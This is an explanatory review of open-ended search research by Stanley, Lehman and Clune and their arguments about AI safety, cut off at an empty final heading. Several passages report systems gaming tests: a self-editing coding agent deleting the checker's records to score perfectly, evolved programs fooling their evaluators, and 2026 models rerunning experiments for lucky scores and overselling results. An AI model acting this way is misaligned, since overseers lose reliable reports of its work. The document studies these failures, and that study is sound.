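# The open-endedness research of Stanley, Lehman and Clune and its arguments about AI safety

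## Searching for novelty instead of a goal

Open-ended search is computer search meant to keep producing new and varied results without a fixed end point. Most machine learning is directed search, in which an algorithm optimises toward one objective that a designer sets in advance. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune have spent much of their careers on open-ended search. They started in evolutionary computation, which evolves programs or neural networks through repeated selection and random variation. Stanley taught at the University of Central Florida and had already co-developed NEAT, a method that starts with very small neural networks and adds connections over the generations. Lehman was his doctoral student, and their collaboration led to Lehman's thesis, *Evolution Through The Search For Novelty* (2012). Clune, who had studied digital organisms at Michigan State University,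 was publishing with Stanley by 2011. The group's later work includes Clune's plan for algorithms that produce general AI, a 2020 paper on why open-ended systems may be hard to control, and Lehman's "Machine Love". All of this work grew out of a claim that Lehman and Stanley first tested on simulated robots in mazes.

The claim concerns a problem called deception. An evolutionary algorithm needs a rule for deciding which candidates reproduce, and the usual rule is a fitness function, which scores how close each candidate is to the goal. Because the score is only a proxy, it can rise steadily along a path that never reaches the goal, while every path that does reach it begins with a step that lowers the score. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them and you have to push them together first.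 Pushing is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to a later one it may not resemble.

Researchers already tried to counter deception by keeping the population diverse or by training candidates on a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley objected that the diversity methods still use the same misleading score to guide the search, and that someone must know the stepping stones in advance to design a sequence of easier tasks. Their alternative, first proposed in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), was to drop the score and select candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. They drew partly on a disputed view in biology that selection often eliminates the beginnings of complex organisms and that complexity grows because life runs out of simple ways to live.

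### The algorithm

Novelty search needs only a small change to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm:

1. Run each candidate and record what it did as a list of numbers. For a maze robot this can be the two coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Measure the distance from that behaviour to every other behaviour in the current population and in the archive, a permanent store of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared.
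3. Average the k smallest of these distances. The result is the candidate's novelty.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Let the candidates with the highest novelty reproduce, with small random changes, and start again.

The score in step 3 is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where x is the candidate and μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours in behaviour.

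In an example with k = 3, robot A stops in a dead end close to the exit, where many robots have stopped before. Its nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away, so its novelty is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Robot B stops in an empty corner far from the exit. Its nearest neighbours are 6, 7 and 8 units away, so its novelty is 7. B reproduces ahead of A, although A ended nearer the exit. The published maze experiment used k = 15 and squared distances. Squaring the distances in this example would give novelties of about 4.7 for A and 49.7 for B. With that experiment's starting threshold of 6, B would also enter the archive, but A would not.

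B's advantage is temporary. Suppose two of its offspring stop one unit from the same corner. The next robot to stop exactly where B did has neighbours at distances 0, 1 and 1, so it scores 0.67 where B scored 7. Selection now favours robots that stop away from the corner. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the goal, so that it can end the search when one does, but this check doesn't affect which robots reproduce.

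Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is more efficient than trying every network, because a very large number of different networks produce the same behaviour, which leaves far fewer behaviours to explore. A two-legged robot, for example, can fall over in only so many ways. Once the archive holds them, a robot has to stay upright for a moment to do anything new. NEAT also orders the search roughly from simple behaviours to complex ones, because it starts with small networks, which can only do simple things.

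The archive's exact role is less clear. Lehman and Stanley credited it with keeping the search from returning to areas it had already explored. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argued that this explanation is incomplete at best, since backtracking is often desirable. A test in the 2011 paper is consistent with their doubt. When Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 entries and let new ones overwrite the oldest, novelty search still solved the harder maze in all 40 runs.

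### The maze and the walking robot

The maze robot had six rangefinders for nearby walls and a crude compass pointing to the exit. A neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. Lehman and Stanley evolved the network with NEAT under three selection rules and kept every other setting the same. The first rule rewarded the novelty of the robot's final position, the second used a conventional fitness function (a constant minus the robot's final distance from the exit), and the third assigned scores at random. They designed two mazes with dead ends leading toward the exit. In the harder one, a successful search had to pass through regions of much lower fitness. They ran each rule 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations (single robot trials) per run.

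| Selection rule | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: mean evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: mean evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 | not given |

On the hard maze, selecting for progress toward the exit worked no better than selecting at random. A later passage in the paper gives the fitness-based result as four runs, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The comparison with random selection also rules out aimless wandering as the explanation for novelty search's success. Novelty search also found smaller networks, averaging about 25 connections on the medium maze, compared with 67 for the fitness-based runs.

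Mazes suit the method, so Lehman and Stanley tried something harder. They simulated a pair of legs with no torso and six controllable joint movements. The network controlling the legs could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. The robot had 15 simulated seconds to get as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for directed search. The best gait from novelty search went 13.7 metres, and the best from directed search went 6.8. More than 40% of the directed runs got stuck on gaits of fewer than four steps, because lunging forward gains some distance but doesn't develop into better walking.

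The walking result is weaker evidence than the maze result. Distances varied more across novelty-based runs (a standard deviation of 2.57 metres) than across fitness-based runs (1.04 metres). The two methods also used different information. The novelty measure recorded the body's position every second, while the fitness function used only the distance between start and finish. Lehman and Stanley argued that adding the extra information to a fitness function would favour one style of walking. They may be right, but the experiment still changed both the search method and the information it used. They also warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply the better method.

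### Quality diversity

Novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution after finding it. A robot that reaches a familiar spot in half the time gets no credit for the speed. One remedy is to add a performance score to the novelty score. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, a 2026 paper still developing the method, uses this difference to distinguish "pure novelty search" from "novelty-augmented optimization". Another remedy is quality diversity, a family of methods that collect many different solutions and improve each within its own kind.

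The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Clune and the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with those features. The algorithm picks a stored solution at random, alters it slightly, tests the result and finds the cell that matches its features. If that cell is empty or holds a solution that performs worse, the algorithm stores the new one there.

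The goal is therefore used again, but only to compare robots within the same cell. A tall, heavy, slow robot never competes with a small, quick one, and its offspring may become the first good occupant of another cell. The finished grid is also useful when a robot's usual behaviour stops working, because the search for a new one can start from the other entries. Mouret and Clune called their first experimental data preliminary and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about performance.

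### Picbreeder and the book

Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, used people instead of hand-written features and distances to decide what to keep. Visitors chose the images they liked from a set of abstract ones, and the site used NEAT to breed a new set from them. They could also publish a result for anyone else to breed from further. According to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, more than 1,000 users had evolved almost 10,000 images by 2014, including recognisable cars, butterflies and faces.

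The group's most frequent example is an image of a skull that Picbreeder users evolved over 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users picked them because they liked them as they were. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six images that users had already evolved and set each one as a target for the same software, with an automatic fitness score in place of the human. The software failed to reach the more complex images, and it reached the simpler ones only with much larger networks than the originals. Since it had produced all six images before, Woolley and Stanley blamed the act of setting a target. However, the experiment also removed human judgment, and a person can notice symmetry and keep it, which a resemblance score does not do.

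Stanley and Lehman generalized these results in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that a measure of progress rewards whatever resembles the goal, but most stepping stones to an ambitious goal do not resemble it, and nobody can list them in advance. A search guided by such a measure therefore discards them, so it is better to collect interesting things for their own sake and see where they lead. Their historical examples follow the same pattern as the skull. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio, and the first general-purpose computers depended on them, but nobody who wanted a computer in 1900 would have started with radio receivers. Similarly, flatworms were a step toward human intelligence but do not look like one.

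Stanley and Lehman concede in the book that objectives are "well and good when they are sufficiently modest", a line Hersh (2015) quotes in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, a glowing review of the book. Hersh, a mathematician, thought the maze results gave quantitative support to scientists who want to follow their curiosity, and he hoped the book would change how governments fund research. Stanley and Lehman also apply the argument to education.

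The experiments support much less than this. The mazes show that one measure of progress, on a map designed to mislead it, does far worse than no measure of progress. Picbreeder shows that the ancestors of a good result can look nothing like it. Neither experiment measures how many real research problems are deceptive. People at a funding agency can also revise a plan that isn't working, whereas the fitness function in the maze was a fixed formula for distance. Lehman and Stanley made a similar distinction in another 2011 paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, which describes the history of discovery as indirect support for their hypothesis and novelty search as the direct evidence.

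The moon landing is the natural counterexample, since a government set an ambitious objective and reached it. *Review Essay* (2026), a long and sympathetic discussion of the book, answers on Stanley and Lehman's behalf that by the 1960s engineers could break the journey into problems they knew how to attack. Nobody could do that in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a cannon. This is a fair answer, but if a goal counts as ambitious only when nobody can see the path to it, then the claim that measured progress will not find the path is close to true by definition. A funder would still need a way to tell beforehand which kind of goal they were considering.

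### Objections and replies

A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a short review on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, would solve the maze efficiently given a good estimate of the remaining distance. This slightly misreads the task, which was to find a neural network that could steer through the maze using its own sensors, not to find a route through a known map. The comment does identify the central point of the dispute, though, because Stanley and Lehman say nobody has a good estimate of the remaining distance to an ambitious goal.

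A more serious difficulty is that novelty search can struggle when the space of possible behaviours is large. Lehman and Stanley found this themselves when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then drive off into empty space, where each new area they reached counted as novel, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. In *Novelty search* (2019), Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that the algorithm behaves in the long run like uniform random sampling of behaviours. If that is right, a target that fills one hundredth of the space takes about 100 samples to hit on average, and the same target in a space a hundred times larger takes about 10,000. Sampling behaviours evenly is still an achievement, because the algorithm can only alter networks and can't directly choose what they will do. But it is little help when the interesting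 behaviours are a tiny part of an enormous space.

Lehman and Stanley replied that directed search did no better in the open maze, with 2 successes in 100, so novelty search's weakness there is not an argument for going back to objectives. They also developed minimal criteria novelty search. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, describe it as giving a novelty of zero to any candidate that fails some basic requirement. In nature, the requirement would be surviving long enough to reproduce. This shrinks the search space but puts some of the designer's knowledge back in.

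Novelty search still uses some of that knowledge, because somebody has to choose how to describe behaviour. Describing a maze robot by where it stops assumes that places matter. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its fitness value instead, so that all robots at the same distance from the exit counted as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Other changes did surprisingly little harm. Recording the robot's position 200 times per trial, which makes a description of 400 numbers, caused no significant loss. Most coarser descriptions also caused no significant loss, although a grid of only 16 squares made the search about three times slower.

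Kistemaker and Whiteson explain the pattern by which candidates the description treats as the same. This does harm only when the candidates' descendants have different prospects, because a promising candidate can then be overlooked for its similarity to a hopeless one. The designer therefore needs to know which features of behaviour matter but not how they matter, which is less than a good fitness function requires. More recent work tries to learn the description. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2025) runs novelty search on a learned representation of what the swarm does, so the designer's influence shifts to how that representation is trained.

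The historical examples have a different weakness, survivorship bias. Vacuum tubes are a famous stepping stone because they led to computers. Many other people in 1900 were following their curiosity into things that led nowhere, and the book's argument would need a count of them, as well as of the planned projects that failed and those that worked. Picbreeder has a milder form of the problem. The skull is one image out of thousands, chosen afterwards because it was striking, and a second Picbreeder with new users would very probably not produce it either. Woolley and Stanley's failures on the complex images are therefore not clear evidence against directed search. Their finding about the simpler images holds up better, because directed search did reproduce those images but still built a larger network. The objection does not apply to the maze experiment, since Lehman and Stanley reported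 every run, including the failures.

### From Florida to Recursive Superintelligence

After the book, Stanley, Lehman and Clune all worked at Uber AI Labs and later at OpenAI. *Jeff Clune CV* lists a senior post at the startup Geometric Intelligence in 2015 and 2016 and, after Uber bought the company, one at Uber AI Labs from 2017 to 2019. Adrien Ecoffet, who later wrote the 2020 safety paper with Clune and Lehman, also worked with them at Uber. At OpenAI, Clune led a research team from 2020 to 2022, and Stanley ran a team devoted to open-endedness. Clune has held a post at the University of British Columbia since 2021 and advised Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025. In January 2026 he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build AI that improves itself. The company launched publicly on 13 May 2026 with fewer than 30 staff and, as reported in Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence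 emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), more than $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, Google's venture capital arm, and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. According to The Next Web (2026), Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs the company with seven co-founders, including Clune. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company says AI will improve itself fastest through "open-ended algorithms".

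## Algorithms designed to produce AI

The idea of using open-ended search to build AI predates Recursive. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed it as a route to general AI, meaning roughly AI at least as smart as people. He thought most researchers were on a "manual" path, inventing parts of intelligence one at a time, such as a kind of memory or a better way to explore, and assuming that somebody would eventually fit them together. He listed more than fifty candidate parts and called the list very partial. He thought assembling the parts might be even harder than inventing them, because they interact in ways that are difficult to predict. Assembly could take a large team years, somewhat like the Apollo programme, whereas he saw academic science as rewarding small teams that publish a few papers a year.

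Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which would learn by itself how to produce general AI. It would learn a neural network's architecture (how its units connect), its learning algorithm and its training environments, all of which researchers normally supply. Researchers would still choose some components, such as the types of artificial neuron.

By 2019, programs that search for good architectures had already produced record-setting image classifiers. Meta-learning, or learning the learning algorithm, had worked on simple problems. A network learns one task in an inner loop, and a slower outer loop alters the network so that it learns the next task better. Evolution worked similarly, producing brains that learn within a lifetime. Hardly anyone had worked on generating environments, which Clune considered the hardest part.

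### Clune's case for the automatic route

Clune expected that AI would come to be designed by learning algorithms rather than by hand, because learned solutions have tended to replace hand-made ones in the history of machine learning. For decades researchers wrote programs by hand to recognise objects in images. Later they designed only the features, such as edge detectors, by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 neural networks learned the features too, and did better.

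Clune also argued from evolution, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. Evolution is a very simple algorithm with no goal of producing intelligence, yet it led from the first replicators to the human mind. Clune conceded that this took "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he made it a research question whether an algorithm could do the same with a feasible amount. Another weakness of the argument is that a single success is little evidence of the odds, because anyone who can cite it must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rare such planets are.

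Clune thought an AI-GA was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he had "high uncertainty" about this. An AI-GA could easily use growing computing power, and small teams could start immediately. He expected the manual path to produce better and more useful systems in the near to medium term, and said the shortage of computing power in 2019 gave it an advantage.

### POET

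The group's first attempt at generating environments was POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. POET has no final target, because Clune thought that rewarding an environment generator for making its learners more intelligent would fail for the same reason that fitness failed in the maze. In an example he borrowed from Stanley and Lehman, nobody could breed human intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests, because they would all score zero.

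*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman et al., 2019) trains simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. A few numbers set each course's gap width, stump height, step size, number of steps and ground roughness. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and trains every walker on its own course throughout the run. At intervals, it copies courses on which the walker scores at least 200 and changes their numbers slightly. It keeps a new course only if its walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel candidates. POET also regularly tests walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker with a copy of any walker that does better.

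In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle forward on its knees, which was good enough there. A copy of it was moved to a new course with small stumps. It kept stumbling on them, but after several hundred rounds of training it stood up and jumped. POET then transferred the standing walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after more training, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. About half of the times POET tested visiting walkers on a course, a visitor replaced the walker already there.

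To see whether the detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had invented and solved. Success meant finishing the course with at least 230 points. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because the penalty for falling was 100 points. Wang and colleagues then trained walkers on a series of courses that changed gradually from flat ground toward the target. This often worked for the easiest group, but not for the two harder groups. POET itself solved no courses in the hardest group when the researchers switched off transfer.

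The comparison with direct training somewhat favours POET because the test courses were ones it had already solved, and POET isn't guaranteed to solve a course that somebody else chooses. Wang and colleagues acknowledged both points. They also gave gradual training as many steps as POET had used along the line of ancestors that led to each solution, which leaves out the computation POET used on other courses in parallel. The test without transfer doesn't depend on these choices in the same way, so it is better evidence that the stepping stones mattered.

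POET could also only vary the list of numbers it started with, so it could make a gap wider but never produce a door or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up paper, conceded that the original still struggled to balance creativity and optimisation. Clune wanted to replace the list with a neural network that could, in principle, generate any environment or training data. In an early test, such a network generated unrecognisable images, yet a second network trained on them learned to read handwritten digits four times faster than it did from real digits.

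### Telling the interesting from the merely new

A generator that can produce any task will mostly produce tasks that aren't worth learning. Suppose an agent in a video game has learned to collect one piece of wood. Collecting two pieces is a new task that the agent can learn, and so is collecting three, so filters for novelty and difficulty don't exclude these tasks. But an agent that spends its training on them will make little progress. In novelty search, the designer avoids this problem by choosing which features of behaviour count towards novelty. In 2019 Clune suggested that a good environment is one where experience from earlier environments speeds up learning, but he wrote that he didn't have an answer.

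*OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang with Lehman, Stanley and Clune, uses a language model to identify interesting tasks. People recognise interesting ideas but struggle to define what makes them interesting, and a search can exploit any simple formula they write down. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, which contains plenty of evidence about what people find worthwhile. OMNI picks tasks that the agent can make progress on and that the model rates as interesting, given what the agent can already do.

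In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model also invents the tasks and writes the code for their environments. It is given a few related earlier tasks when it proposes a new one. A second check then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive to judge whether it is interestingly new. This check helps because the archive is too long for the model to process all at once, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one.

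The model's judgment is still a proxy for human interest, though a much richer one than the distance between two sets of coordinates. If Stanley and Lehman are right that nobody recognises most stepping stones in advance, a model that learned from people will miss some of them too.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper with Clune as a senior author, applies open-ended search to programs that edit their own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any change, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

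The programs are coding agents. Each consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which gives the model its tools and organises its work. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the surrounding code changes:

1. Start an archive with one basic agent that can run commands and edit files.
2. Pick a parent from the archive. A high score improves an agent's chances and having many offspring reduces them, but every agent keeps some chance.
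3. Let the parent examine the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, propose one improvement and write it into a copy of its code.
4. Test the new agent on a few coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, in which agents modify real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on whichever benchmark the agents hadn't evolved on.

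| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements were ones a human engineer might have made, such as adding more precise editing tools, or attempting each task several times and choosing the best result. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. In another, without an archive, each agent had to build on the latest version, so one bad change held back everything after it. With the archive, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their own parents.

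The starting agent was deliberately basic, so some gains were easy, and picking the best of some 80 agents by score slightly overstates how good that agent is. The last two rows of the table partly address the second problem, because they show agents tested on a benchmark they had not seen before, although the agent developed on Polyglot gained little on SWE-bench. The best agents matched or beat open-source agents designed by people, but not the best closed ones, and a SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The system is also modest compared with Clune's 2019 proposal, since it did not change the network's architecture, its learning algorithm or the training tasks.

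The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed, a restriction that later systems loosen. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

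Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, with time limits and restricted network access. The agents could change only their own Python code. The archive recorded every change for people to review. The researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents.

Zhang and colleagues did find cheating in a separate experiment, where they used the system to try to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this, using a checker whose code the agents couldn't see. One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its lineage, but it still had the fault. Its code no longer kept the records that the checker used to detect the fault, although its instructions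 had said to leave those records alone. They report that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code.

Researchers in evolutionary computation had known for decades that evolving programs can satisfy a test without doing what the researchers intended. Lehman, Clune and many colleagues collected first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one case, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and its competitors perfect marks. In another, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing under test conditions while still reproducing quickly everywhere else.

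The anecdotes and the single case from 2025 don't show how often this happens. They do show that it doesn't take a sophisticated program, since the older programs arose from random mutation and had no access to anyone's intentions. The 2025 case is more troubling in one respect, because a language model wrote the change even though its instructions prohibited it in plain English.

### The forecast in 2026

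The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people will design the learning algorithm of general AI directly, as they have designed the well-known ones so far. An outer loop that searches for learning algorithms is slow because it has to run a whole course of learning to test each change, so Byrnes expects it to contribute only a little of the design. In a 2021 experiment he discusses, a search found a new formula for a reinforcement learning program to minimise. He estimates that the formula contained at most 104 bits of information, while people had written all the code around it, probably thousands of lines. Clune had cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods which exploit massive computing power win in the long run. Byrnes replies that Sutton's winners were all learning algorithms that people wrote.

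Critics of Byrnes argued that the outer loop had already produced a learning algorithm in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Byrnes doubted that this kind of learning could amount to general AI by itself, because the network's weights don't change while it runs.

Events have so far favoured Byrnes on architecture and training method. The leading models of 2026 still build on the transformer, a network design published in 2017, and they learned from vast amounts of human writing and other human data, not from worlds that an algorithm invented. The manual path Clune described hasn't happened either, since nobody assembled hundreds of separate parts. Companies instead made great progress by giving a few general components enough data and computing power.

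Clune's paper allowed for some of this. He suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet, so that it could set tasks from textbooks and online videos. He also wrote that if a few simple building blocks turned out to be enough, this would vindicate the AI-GA approach. That makes the forecast too easy to satisfy, because a few simple components that people invented and trained on human writing are very different from an algorithm that discovers its own architecture and curriculum. If today's models count as general AI, the human-designed approach produced it first. Otherwise, either approach could still be first, and the human-designed models may themselves take over the search for better ones.

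*Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of the AI newsletter Import AI, reported that AI had already automated a major component of AI research and development, including much of the writing and checking of code. It cited estimates by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. These estimates rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

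Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to devise a training technique as good as a recently published human one that neither had seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training, and Sol seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they oversold the results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the published technique in training came closer but still fell short, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

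That test covered a single problem and used a successful human paper as the standard. On 2 December, Yi and Gosai (2026) reported a broader test in *Introducing RSI Bench*, with 45 tasks from AI research. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the initial stage of training a model. On some tasks, a perfect score may be unattainable for anyone.

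AI has done better against ordinary human competition. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. However, the human researchers had at most eight hours each, and the problems suited automation because each training run took about half an hour and public benchmarks could be used to score the results.

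Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, released on 11 June 2026, describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It pursues many lines of research at once. The system set new records on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level code that runs on graphics processors. People chose these targets, each of which gives the system a number to improve, and Recursive has yet to publish a system that finds its own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies that tested agents on research questions without a number to improve, taken from unpublished papers. The agents completed the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

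## Why open-ended search may be hard to control

When Clune proposed AI-GAs, he warned that they would be more dangerous than AI that people build piece by piece. He wrote that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something more intelligent than we are. The process might take off suddenly. Researchers could achieve very little with a certain amount of computing power for years, until one of them happened to combine the right components and the same amount was enough. That researcher might find out only afterwards. Clune thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected plenty of visible progress first. He also thought that no amount of computing power would suddenly make a text generator sentient. Whether or not he was right, text generators have since gained abilities that nobody programmed into them, such as GPT-3's learning from examples in its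 prompt, so unexpected gains are not peculiar to AI-GAs.

Clune also worried about the values an AI might acquire. A researcher who copied the ruthless competition of natural evolution might produce an AI that is good at violence and deception, because those traits help an agent survive such competition. This could happen without the researcher intending it or even noticing that the rules rewarded those traits. If ruthless competition were a faster way to build AI, or people believed it was, some organisations would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

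An AI-GA would probably also produce a very large system that nobody understood, whereas engineers who assemble a machine know something about each part. Clune conceded that this difference might not matter much, because people already struggled to understand the small neural networks of 2019.

Finally, Clune asked whether the agents themselves might suffer. Evolution involved an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and a simulation that repeated the process might too. He argued that a perfect simulation of a human brain and body would probably feel what a person feels, and he saw no good reason to think that complex artificial agents never would. The comparison is weaker for the far simpler agents in an AI-GA's early stages, though, and he left open how anyone would recognise pain in them.

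### Three levels of incentives

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, looked more closely at where an agent's values come from. They distinguished three levels:

- The **ideal objective** is what the designer wants from the system, safety included.
- The **explicit incentives** are what the search procedure in fact rewards.
- The **agent incentives** are what an agent produced by the search ends up pursuing.

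Their main example is biological evolution, which they treated as if somebody had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence, the ideal objective. The explicit incentives were to survive and reproduce, which have no obvious connection with intelligence, let alone with being beneficial. The agent incentives are human drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which worked well enough as proxies for survival and reproduction in our ancestors. Hunger made them eat when food was scarce, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

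In directed search, designers usually reward the result they want directly. Someone who wants a program to classify images accurately rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentives are a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to the desired result. For example, Lehman and Stanley wanted a robot that reached the exit of a maze, but novelty search rewarded robots for stopping somewhere new. Ecoffet and colleagues compared the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who can set rules for companies but can't decide what they will invent.

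This makes safety hard to add. A classifier's designer can penalise a harmful kind of error. The designer of an open-ended search can penalise harmful behaviour in the current agents, but cannot reliably predict how the penalty will affect their distant descendants. Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones has the same implication, since it suggests that nobody can list the steps that lead to a dangerous invention any more than those that lead to a great one.

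Although indirect incentives weaken control over what the search produces, people can still test the finished agents and throw away the bad ones. But agents can evolve to pass the test, as Ofria's digital organisms did when they stopped reproducing only under test conditions.

### Departing from what evolution rewards

The 2020 paper's most distinctive claim is that "nearly everything of moral worth results from humanity transcending the explicit incentives" of evolution. Reason evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. People then used it to question their own desires and to build institutions that serve other ends, such as justice and the flourishing of sentient life. A society that maximised reproduction would discard most of this as inefficient.

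The claim conflicts with a common approach to AI safety, which is to make an agent pursue exactly what its training rewards and to treat any deviation as a danger. That approach makes sense when the reward describes what the designer wants. But an agent that evolved in a simulated world and perfectly followed its explicit incentives would care only about surviving and reproducing, so its designer should hope that it departs from those incentives.

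Human history doesn't show that an AI's departure from its explicit incentives would be welcome. An agent can depart from those incentives without getting any closer to the ideal objective, and people have done so in many ways, including drug addiction. We also approve of humanity's departure because we judge it by the values we ended up with. But in this comparison the designer of an AI corresponds to evolution, and an AI that departed from its incentives might equally approve of its new values, even if they were bad for us. Human morality also probably developed in part through a long period of living in groups that depended on cooperation. An agent with a different history might lack similar moral feelings for its reasoning to build on.

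Ecoffet and colleagues don't predict that artificial agents would turn out well. They accept that there is relatively strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of ability can go with any goal. Under this thesis, a superintelligent machine could devote itself to making paperclips while understanding how trivial that is. But they also mention moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If it is correct, they say, capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the moral judgements that we would reach. They note that philosophers still debate moral realism. Even if it is true, an agent could know that something is wrong and not care. The hopeful conclusion therefore also assumes that recognising a moral truth moves any rational agent to act on it.

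### Evidence on steering

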